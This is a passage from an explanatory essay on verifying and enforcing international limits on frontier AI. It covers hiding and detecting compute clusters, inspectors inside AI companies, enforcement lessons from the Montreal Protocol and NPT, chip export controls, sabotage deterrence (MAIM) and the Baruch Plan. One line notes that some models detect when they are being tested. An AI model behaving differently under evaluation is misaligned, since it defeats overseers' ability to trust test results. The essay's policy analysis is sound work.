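The state could stay out of the electricity company's records by generating its own power. But a gas plant that turned half its fuel's energy into electricity would give off another 150 megawatts of heat, making the site easier to find with a thermal camera.

It could also put the cluster under the sea, where the water would carry the heat away. The rise in water temperature is roughly

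temperature rise = heat ÷ (4 million × current speed × width × depth),

with the heat in watts, the speed in metres a second and the distances in metres. The width is that of the cluster, and the depth is that of the water that mixes with the warm outflow. For 200 megawatts, a current of 0.17 metres a second, a cluster 100 metres wide and a mixing depth of 10 metres, the water warms by 0.3°C. The sea's surface temperature naturally varies by at least that much, and coastal currents are usually faster, so a thermal satellite probably wouldn't find the cluster.

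Sound would help a little more. The transformers would hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, and an underwater microphone might pick that up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But the microphone would usually have to be in the suspected state's waters, and ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies.

Teague and colleagues think the state would be more likely to give itself away while building and repairing the cluster. Only about sixty ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps twenty or thirty can lay the heavy power cables this site would need. Large training runs also break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have an interruption about every half hour. Many failures need a repair crew, and boats that kept returning to the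 same patch of sea would attract attention.

A state that cheated would probably hide its AI chips in a mine or in a building disguised as an ordinary factory. Technicians could come and go unnoticed, and lorries could deliver the equipment in normal shipments. A mine would still have to get rid of its heat, which could reveal it. Instruments can also detect vibration underground, but only if someone places them nearby. The best evidence might come from chips that are unaccounted for or from one of the many people who worked at the site.

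The state could also divide the chips among many sites. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI said that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of AI compute. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would be near the limit of what satellites can find, although training one model across them would be slower and harder.

Once analysts suspect a site, inspectors need permission to enter it. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives each member the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and that state can't refuse. No member has used this right. Demanding an inspection amounts to publicly accusing another government, which is a serious step, so an AI agreement might need routine visits to random sites so that inspections don't imply an accusation.

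### Checking a ban on research

Researchers can develop many new methods on little hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. The Scher agreement would let anyone keep twice that many without monitoring, so counting chips can't enforce a ban on research. The paper lists 28 other measures, five of which encourage compliance or keep dangerous knowledge from spreading rather than detect violations.

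It relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect secret projects. Governments could offer informants money and asylum for their families. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10–30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. This approach suits secret programmes because staff can report a project even when its building is hidden. But the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected fourteen years after the ban on biological weapons took effect, and a restriction on AI could fail long before anyone came forward.

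Known AI companies are easier to check. They could let software review their code and experiment records and report only suspected violations, so that inspectors would rarely read trade secrets. Companies already use similar tools to look for bugs. Before relying on the software, each government would need to know that the company had given it all the relevant code and that nobody had sabotaged it. Inspectors could also examine large training runs for unfamiliar methods. This would limit what secret researchers gained from their work, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at scale, and inspectors would be monitoring most large clusters.

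Other measures on the list look much weaker. Five or more employees could regularly sign statements that their company was doing no forbidden research, but a company intent on cheating would find five people willing to lie. Staff could take lie detector tests, as all CIA and NSA staff do, but scientists haven't established that such tests are reliable. Inspectors could test new models for unexplained improvements, but they have no dependable way to show that a model can't do something, and some models detect when they are being tested.

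The paper also gives a "speculative" estimate that criminal penalties and lost investment would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. A ban could therefore achieve a lot even if inspectors missed many violations, because most companies and investors would stop once the work became illegal. However, the paper predicts that AI will do a growing share of research. A secret project might then need only chips and a stolen model, and its smaller staff would include fewer potential whistleblowers.

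### American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies

Felix Choussat and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) that governments needn't wait for new sensors. They propose that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of how the company used its chips. They would have read-only access and no power to give orders.

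This could work quickly because the companies already collect most of the information. They log experiments to keep track of expensive chips, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could start with the jobs using the most compute and have AI systems search the rest for signs of violations. They could also check rules whose violation wouldn't show up in power use, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work unsupervised or a ban on letting them start training runs. METR's evaluators already have some of this access at Anthropic, but the company invited them, and they don't work for a rival government.

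The main drawback of inspections is that they would expose secrets. American and Chinese inspectors would see how each other's companies train their models. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs and publish papers, and a state can bribe staff or break into computers. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* offers some evidence for this. It describes a report whose authors learned of an attack on a leading American company's AI data centre in which intellectual property was stolen.

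But an inspector with a legal right to read everything could follow a company's whole research programme from day to day, while a spy gets only some of its methods, perhaps months late. If the agreement later collapsed, the country that had been behind would know most of what the leader knew, and the race would resume with the two closer together. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader takes the biggest risks when its lead is small. If American companies are six to twelve months ahead, as Amodei estimates, they would also have more to lose from mutual inspection, and Washington would have to value the slowdown more than the part of its lead it gave up.

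Choussat and Khoja compare their inspectors with the Americans and Russians who counted each other's nuclear warheads. Warhead inspections revealed much less than AI inspections would, because the host could cover the warheads so that visitors saw how many a missile carried but not how they worked. But an AI inspector has to understand an experiment to judge whether it breaks the rules.

Governments could limit the loss of secrets by keeping inspectors away from model weights, letting them take notes only on company computers, and using software for the first round of review. Each limit would also make it easier for a dishonest company to hide violations. The two countries might still accept the loss of secrets if both feared an uncontrolled AI more than each other, which is the condition Choussat and Khoja set for their plan. They compare this situation to the late 1980s, when Washington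 and Moscow let inspectors into military sites they had kept secret for decades.

The plan covers only laboratories that the inspectors know about. To find others, Choussat and Khoja would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, and use satellite images and electricity data. They think this would give high confidence that no laboratory had been missed. It might for projects as big as today's frontier training runs, but it would do less to rule out a military laboratory with a few thousand chips.

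### Can anyone check an AI agreement as they check warheads?

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University in Australia, thinks countries could not reliably check whether others were complying. "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor," he writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. He argues that a warhead programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, whereas the ingredients of AI are spread across the world economy. Each government would therefore have to slow down without knowing whether its rival had done the same. Amir prefers rules that benefit a country even if others don't follow them, such as human control over lethal weapons.

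Amir is right about the model itself. Nobody can tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights, and testing shows only what the testers managed to get it to do. Supporters of verification reply that inspectors can count chips instead, much as they account for uranium. This answers much of Amir's objection as long as dangerous models need tens of thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors also don't need perfect equipment. Ansari argues that monitoring devices should meet the IAEA's standard, which requires only that an inspector can tell if someone has interfered with them.

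Many of the tools for doing this are not ready:

| Tool | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | In use |
| Intelligence work, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers | In use for other purposes |
| Outside evaluators in an AI company | In use at Anthropic, by invitation |
| Current sensor that detects forbidden work | Prototype, tested on one chip |
| Power meter that detects training in a whole building | Tested only in simulation |
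| Device that records a cluster's network traffic for inspectors | Schematic design, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) |
| Tamper-resistant meter inside the chip | Proposed, with no working prototype |
| Software that reviews code for treaty violations | Proposed, though similar tools find bugs |
| American and Chinese inspectors in each other's companies | Proposed |

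An agreement signed in 2027 would depend mainly on satellites, informants, sales records and human inspectors. Only the inspectors could check detailed limits on research straight away, so the two governments would have to reveal the most secrets at the start. They could reduce the inspectors' access later if the sensors proved reliable.

The comparison with uranium weakens over time. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and physics limits how far that figure can fall. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given AI capability by about two thirds a year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need about 33,000 in a year, 11,000 in two years and fewer than 4,000 in three. By then the cluster would be too small for satellites to find reliably.

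Restricting research would slow this down. If a ban cut progress to a tenth of its present rate, the fall from 100,000 chips to 11,000 would take twenty years instead of two. Inspectors who count chips therefore depend on a research ban, which they can't enforce that way. The ban relies most heavily on people being willing to report their colleagues.

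## Making violations costly and membership worthwhile

There is no world government to punish the violations that inspectors or informants expose, so the members of an agreement have to rely on what they can give each other and what they can take away. In the two-state game with no risk of disaster, building always earned a state 2 more than holding back. A guaranteed penalty of more than 2 for building, or a reward of more than 2 for holding back, would therefore make holding back the better choice whatever the other state did. If members detect only half of all violations, the penalty has to be more than 4.

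Punishment also costs the countries that impose it. A country that cuts off trade with a violator loses customers, so it would rather leave the punishment to others. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, largely avoided this problem, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had much more trouble with it.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. A country that gave up CFCs would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with every other country.

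Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. At first it required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, but later amendments required them to phase out CFCs completely by 1996 and poorer countries to do so by 2010.

The Montreal Protocol made it expensive to stay out. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also agreed to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 1 unit, and losing all its foreign trade in them would cost it 3. If members make up a share m of the world market, staying out costs 3 × m, so joining is the better choice once m is above a third. Each new member raises the cost of staying out, but until m passes that threshold, countries wait for each other to join. The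 protocol took effect only after countries with at least two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so it probably began above the threshold for most countries. Members also had a selfish reason to enforce the import ban, because it protected their own manufacturers from rivals who still used CFCs.

China and India at first refused to join the Montreal Protocol because they expected hundreds of millions of households to buy their first refrigerator. The treaty already gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 members added a fund to cover these countries' extra cost of switching from ozone-depleting chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

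Substitutes for CFCs made all this affordable. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, expected to sell the substitutes. It came out in favour of international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

When Russia said in 1995 that it would miss the Montreal Protocol's deadline for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, the other members restricted its exports of those chemicals, and donors paid it to close the factories that made them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and production of the main chemicals it covers has almost ended.

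### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons. All other members had to renounce them and accept inspectors. In return they could get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate about disarmament.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had some major successes. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined in 1991. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory. But in most cases, the treaty's offer of civilian technology probably wasn't the main reason countries gave up weapons or the means to make them. In the 1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for weapons. It depended on the American army for protection, and it gave up the purchase after the United States put their alliance in doubt.

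Offering technology also created a danger. India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control such sales. In 2008 the group exempted India from some of its rules, giving it much of what treaty members had received for renouncing the bomb. The five recognised nuclear states together still have well over 10,000 warheads, and many other members complain that the five have not kept their promise to work towards disarmament.

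### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, after the Soviet Union promised to supply it with power reactors, which never arrived. In 1992, inspectors exposed its false plutonium declaration. They then asked to visit two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

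In October 1994 the United States offered a new bargain. North Korea would freeze its plutonium production under inspection in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two power reactors, with a target date of 2003. The freeze lasted eight years. But oil shipments often came late, and builders poured the first concrete for the reactors only in August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The oil shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January 2003 it declared that it had left the treaty.

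In a post, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls North Korea a good example of how to deal with a country that stays outside an AI agreement, because most of the world responded with "crippling sanctions". But the response took years. The UN Security Council did nothing in 2003, when China and Russia opposed action, and imposed its first sanctions in 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. The harshest sanctions came in 2016 and 2017. In 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the sanctions. By then North Korea had about fifty warheads, by common estimates.

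Sanctions made North Korea much poorer without making it give up the bomb, and its leaders were willing to let the population suffer. A slow response would be even more harmful with AI, because better methods would soon let a violator build dangerous AI with far fewer chips. Members of an AI agreement would have to decide on penalties beforehand and apply them within weeks of a violation.

### What an AI agreement could offer and withhold

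MIRI's post describes rewards and penalties for the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Most have a counterpart in one of the older treaties:

| | Montreal Protocol | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Proposed AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for members | Money for switching, extra time | Civilian nuclear technology | Supervised compute, safe AI applications, help with monitoring costs |
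| Substitute for what they give up | Other coolants | Power reactors, an ally's protection | AI models below the danger level |
| Cost of staying out | No trade in the chemicals with members | Limits on nuclear imports | No advanced chips or chipmaking machines, no sales of AI services to members |
| Response to a violator | Trade restrictions and help to comply | Referral to the Security Council | Sanctions, then cyberattacks, then seizure or destruction of hardware |

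A major advantage of supervised compute over a nuclear reactor as a reward is that the provider can withdraw it. India kept its reactor, but a country that uses AI on someone else's servers loses access as soon as the owner closes the account. Members could therefore share the benefits of AI without giving anyone the means to break the agreement.

The same advantage would worry the recipients. After the June order against Anthropic's models, a country whose hospitals or banks relied on American servers would want a guarantee that it would lose access only for breaking the agreement, not over an unrelated dispute about tariffs.

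Safe models are also an incomplete substitute for dangerous ones. Refrigerator owners wanted cold food and didn't care which gas produced it. Many countries similarly want AI for medicine, education and business, and a safe model could meet most of those needs. But a government that wants to be stronger than its rivals gains no advantage from a model they also have. Access to safe models would therefore appeal most to countries with no chance of reaching the frontier, and least to the United States and China.

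Countries outside the agreement would struggle to get chips. MIRI argues that if the United States, China and their close allies joined, no other country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, and outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. With those members, the agreement would begin far above the tipping point in the Montreal example. MIRI also proposes making it illegal for anyone in a member country to fund, teach or host forbidden research abroad. It wants members to pay for former AI developers to move into safer work, so that a rogue state would have to offer more to hire them.

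Refusing to sell chips hurts the seller, since Nvidia loses revenue on every chip it can't export. The Montreal Protocol's ban on refrigerators made with CFCs, by contrast, helped manufacturers in member countries. A ban on AI services from outside the agreement would work more like the refrigerator ban, because it would protect companies that had paid for safety measures from cheaper competitors that had not.

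### Do American chip controls help or hurt?

The United States already denies its best chips to China. The Reuters explainer *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* describes how often the policy has changed. Washington first restricted sales in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, partly because chip designers were selling products made to fall just below the limits. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule. Late in 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. By the end of May 2026 his administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. Many of those chips may never have shipped if Bessent is right that the companies are ordering few H200s.

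Chinese companies could also legally rent better chips in countries such as Singapore. According to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investors' site, the rule of 16 November addresses this by requiring exporters to get a licence, above a threshold of roughly 750 H100s, to supply a data centre anywhere if Chinese companies might use its chips. Existing operators have 90 days to adjust.

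The article also cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which expects China to have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026. Before the rule, the institute expected China to add another 1.3 million in 2027, about half of that by renting chips abroad. Tim Fist of the institute thinks the rule could halve the rented part. China would then add about 975,000 and end 2027 with 11% less compute than it would have had otherwise. That would be a setback for Chinese developers, but it wouldn't keep them from training large models.

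Supporters of the controls think they help bring about a deal. China has little reason to accept joint limits if it expects to win a race, and a country that gives up its advantage before negotiations start has nothing left to trade. Opponents reply that the United States has plenty of other ways to pressure China, but that the two countries lack trust. Washington introduced the controls to stay ahead, so Beijing can reasonably suspect that an American proposal for joint limits has the same purpose.

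A penalty gives leverage only if the other side can do something to end it. The Montreal Protocol let a non-member escape the trade ban by meeting the treaty's limits. The United States does not appear to have told China which limits on AI would lead it to lift the chip controls, so China would gain nothing by accepting any. Washington has traded away such a control before. In the spring of 2025 it restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and it lifted the restriction that July after Beijing agreed to speed up exports of rare earths. But the United States got minerals in return, not a limit on AI, and it had to give way partly because China could retaliate.

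China could retaliate again. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) noted that Washington announced the November rule while Trump was preparing to meet Xi. In *Nvidia*, a post for the American magazine National Review, Stuttaford (2026) welcomed the rule as overdue but asked how Beijing would respond.

The leverage may also shrink with time. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that strict controls give the Chinese market to rivals such as Huawei, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, but Huawei has announced that its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule.

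Lifting US export controls on AI chips would be a strange reward for joining an agreement to restrict AI, since it would give China more compute for training. The United States could instead offer chips that stay in monitored data centres, or chips that can only run approved models, once such chips exist in large numbers. China would then get more of the economic benefits of AI without getting closer to a dangerous model. The controls currently slow China somewhat and add to its grievances, but the United States isn't using them to get an agreement.

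### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Sabotage is the most extreme penalty, and some strategists think states would resort to it even without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that any major power would disable a rival's project before letting the rival gain sole control of a superintelligence, because the rival could then dominate everyone else. If every state expects this, none should try to gain sole control. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim would strike back.

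The sabotage would begin with spying and hidden interference in training, and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The three want governments to make this less dangerous by discussing beforehand what would provoke an attack, letting each other check on AI projects, and building data centres far from cities.

Despite the name, the threat works differently from nuclear deterrence. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple condition for a nuclear first strike. Suppose a state would gain V by disarming its enemy, would suffer damage D if the enemy could still retaliate, and would pay a cost I for the attack in either case. If the chance of disarming the enemy is π, attacking is worthwhile only when

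V > (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π.

With I at 1 and D at 100, a state with a 90% chance of success (π) would attack for a prize worth more than about 12. With a 10% chance, it would attack only for a prize worth more than 910. Submarines and hidden missiles keep π low, so states can safely wait. The paper argues that waiting is not safe in a race to human-level AI, because the loser could not retaliate against the winner and would also suffer if the winner lost control of its AI. A state that wants to stop its rival therefore has to act before the rival's project succeeds, and MAIM tries to stabilise this situation.

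### Can each side see the other's progress?

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that the United States and China could judge each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms mostly aren't. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals. Missing an advance could let a rival win. A spy agency could also make the opposite mistake and start a needless conflict, for example by seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that it was racing for superintelligence. A government that fears an attack based on such an error may decide to attack first.

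Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and that talks and inspections under MAIM would reduce them. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers an unrestrained race, but it assumes that states would get the inspections. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this reasoning is circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, yet they can't make a convincing threat until they can see whether a rival has crossed the line. They could avoid this problem by threatening other targets until the rival opened its laboratories, but that would look a lot like blackmail.

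### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are hard to hide, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of chips for months or years. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reply that a state could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move its training elsewhere or spread it over many sites.

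Delay may not be enough, because the prize is so large. Suppose that a project costs C, that success would be worth V, and that sabotage stops it with probability s. Continuing still pays on average if

(1 − s) × V > C.

To make a project unprofitable, sabotage has to work 90% of the time if success is worth ten times the cost, and 99% of the time if it is worth a hundred times the cost. The known examples fall well short. The MIRI essay notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment, probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis has taken part in war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides slowed down but kept going, though he admits that this is a small sample.

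In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise the related objection that a state would lose its AI project whether it gave in to the threat or ignored it and was sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that the threat should apply only to especially dangerous methods, above all to AI systems that design their successors without people. A state that avoided those methods could keep the rest of its AI industry. They also point out that protecting a forbidden project would cost a state a lot of money, slow it down and reveal its intentions.

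This creates a problem for a restriction on finished models, which requires developers to guard their weights against the best foreign hackers, while MAIM works only if those hackers can still get in and disable a project. A company could in theory protect the weights and leave its power supply exposed, but a rival that saw American data centres becoming harder to penetrate might not know whether the new defences were meant to prevent theft or sabotage.

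### What would provoke an attack, and what would follow

A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney compare this to slicing a salami, because no single step is large enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks has suggested a clear line, which a country would cross once it had thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects this research to take months to produce a superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. Abecassis thinks the research could move too fast for rivals to act, and that waiting until it starts leaves almost no room for mistakes.

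Events in 2026 support the concern about gradual steps. When people at Anthropic and Google reported early signs of recursive self-improvement, no government publicly threatened sabotage. Perhaps governments consider the present level too low to justify a threat, or don't yet believe the companies.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work even when the line is vague. American generals have hinted that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a devastating cyberattack on essential infrastructure. They haven't specified how devastating it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. But everyone would recognise a national blackout as an attack, whereas training an AI model is a normal business activity. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over something that looks so harmless. They add that a government might still take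 the risk if it could see that the other side's AI was improving explosively, as the United States took the risk of war in the Cuban missile crisis.

The attacker also has to expect a response. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American hints about nuclear retaliation would apply to a Chinese cyberattack on US data centres if it did enough damage. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that small, early acts of sabotage would warn a rival without provoking it. They concede that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading countries' models.

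### Earlier limits and milder penalties

Abecassis would keep the threat but apply it at an earlier stage, where a violation is easier to see. A state could object to an illegal chip factory or an undeclared data centre long before anyone trained a dangerous model. People would lose some of the benefits of AI, but there would be time for warnings and sanctions. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues follows this approach. It allows members to use force against a project to build superintelligence, including narrowly targeted air strikes, but only as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. Scher and colleagues want this in writing so that a government that expects to benefit from superintelligence knows what would happen if it tried to build it.

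Other strategists would rather reduce the fear that leads to such attacks. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient so that attacks on it would achieve less. This is close to the opposite of MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Resilience would make war over AI less tempting, but it would also make a country that broke an agreement harder to stop.

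Most of these penalties would work far better against a small country than against the United States or China, the most likely violators. Both have a veto in the Security Council and nuclear weapons to deter an air strike. In practice, each could be punished only by the other, which could withhold exports it needs. The United States and its allies could cut off chips and chipmaking machines, and China could cut off rare earths. This would hurt industry in both countries, so neither would do it over a minor violation. Unlike an air strike, though, a cutoff could be reversed once the other country complied again.

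## Who would run the restricted facilities

Countries that can check compliance with an agreement and punish violations still have to decide who keeps the restricted models and chips. They could leave them with today's companies under supervision, put them in national programmes, or hand them to an international body. The United States proposed such a body for nuclear energy in 1946, and several plans for AI closely resemble that proposal.

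### Companies, national programmes or a joint body

The smallest change would be to let companies run the facilities under a regulator's supervision. In a 2026 essay on slowing AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, compares this arrangement with American aviation. Manufacturers compete to build planes, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies them without building any. An AI company would have to convince a regulator that its next model was safe before training it. The regulator could stop a company without having powerful AI of its own, and competitors could keep their secrets from each other. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that this could work inside one country.

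In a national programme, the government would build the AI itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what should happen if the US government took direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It recommends that officials keep assessing whether they are on course to control systems smarter than people, and keep the option of abandoning rapid development. The state's security services could probably protect the AI's weights better than a company could. But the government would be judging the safety of its own project, and rival states would have reason to see it as an attempt to dominate them.

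The aviation model would be harder to use between rival states, because an international regulator would have to see the same company secrets that foreign inspectors would. Carlsmith considers this one of the hardest problems. States could avoid it by approving no new models, or by sharing their methods and perhaps building the AI together. Even the hardwired pause would need someone to run its internationally controlled scientific preserves.

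### An authority that would own the uranium

In March 1946 Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, submitted a plan for nuclear energy to President Truman. They argued that inspectors alone could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons while countries ran their own nuclear industries (Atomic Archive, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*).

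The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. The Authority would run the mines, the refineries, and the reactors and separation plants that could make material for bombs. Countries could still operate small research reactors, and later some power stations, under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority.

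This would have made violations much easier to recognise. An inspector at a national uranium mine would have to find out where all the ore was going. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owners intended. A similar rule for AI would spare inspectors the difficult job of telling training from inference, because any large cluster of AI chips not run by the joint body would be illegal.

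The Authority would also do its own research on atomic explosives, and would therefore know more about making them than anyone else. Acheson and Lilienthal thought that only the best-informed organisation could tell where dangerous work began, and that its engineers would make better inspectors than people who only inspected.

The 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report on controlling atomic energy proposed two precautions that would be weaker for AI. The first was to lease out only "denatured" fuel, altered to make it unsuitable for bombs, which is a little like releasing a model with safeguards that somebody might remove. The second was to spread the plants around the world, so that no country would gain a large advantage by seizing those on its territory. A country that seized a nuclear plant might still have needed a year to produce a bomb, but a government that seized a data centre holding a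 finished model could start using it almost immediately.

### Baruch's penalties and the Soviet refusal

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the president would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, and he trusted Baruch to defend American interests.

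*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept most of the Authority's powers and added punishments for five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for these offences because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate.

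The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that this went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded the speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal within days. Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, described it in a telegram as an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones. Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to the Soviet side, points out that the new body would have decided by majority vote and that the United States clearly had the majority. The Soviet Union would have had no veto, so a group of American allies could have punished it.

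The two governments also disagreed about who should give something up first. Baruch offered to stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones only after a full system of control was working. One of the Authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, including Soviet deposits. So the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and abandoned its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's version would have taken away the American bombs before anyone could check for Soviet ones. According to OSTI, a US government history site, Washington was demobilising its army quickly and relied on the bomb to deter Soviet troops in Europe.

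The UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposal on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but the plan had effectively failed within weeks. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949.

### Could the two sides have agreed?

Historians still disagree about this. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, which suggests that no offer would have satisfied him. Documents from his personal archive also support this view. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarises them as showing that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or even desirable.

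But most of these documents date from the last three months of 1946, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. They show how Stalin reacted to Baruch's plan after months of argument about it, so they can't settle how he would have responded to a more generous offer a year earlier. Other historians put more of the blame on Washington, for the veto clause and for keeping its bombs until the end of the transition. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government was willing to take the risks the other required. That seems the safest conclusion, since each government's opening offer left the other exposed during the transition.

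Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, as a lesson for later technologies, that radical plans for international control can win broad support but that some of it may be "tenuous and cynical". A government can gain credit by endorsing a plan it expects its rival to reject. An American or Chinese offer to share control of AI would deserve similar suspicion until the country making it had given something up.

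Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. After the Baruch Plan failed, countries eventually settled for the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, and several more acquired nuclear weapons. A restriction on AI might not be able to tolerate as many failures.

### One laboratory for the world

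The closest AI equivalent of the Authority is the consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. It would do all the world's advanced AI development in a single secure facility. Everywhere else, a moratorium would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same ceiling as in the treaty by Scher and colleagues. Narrower systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

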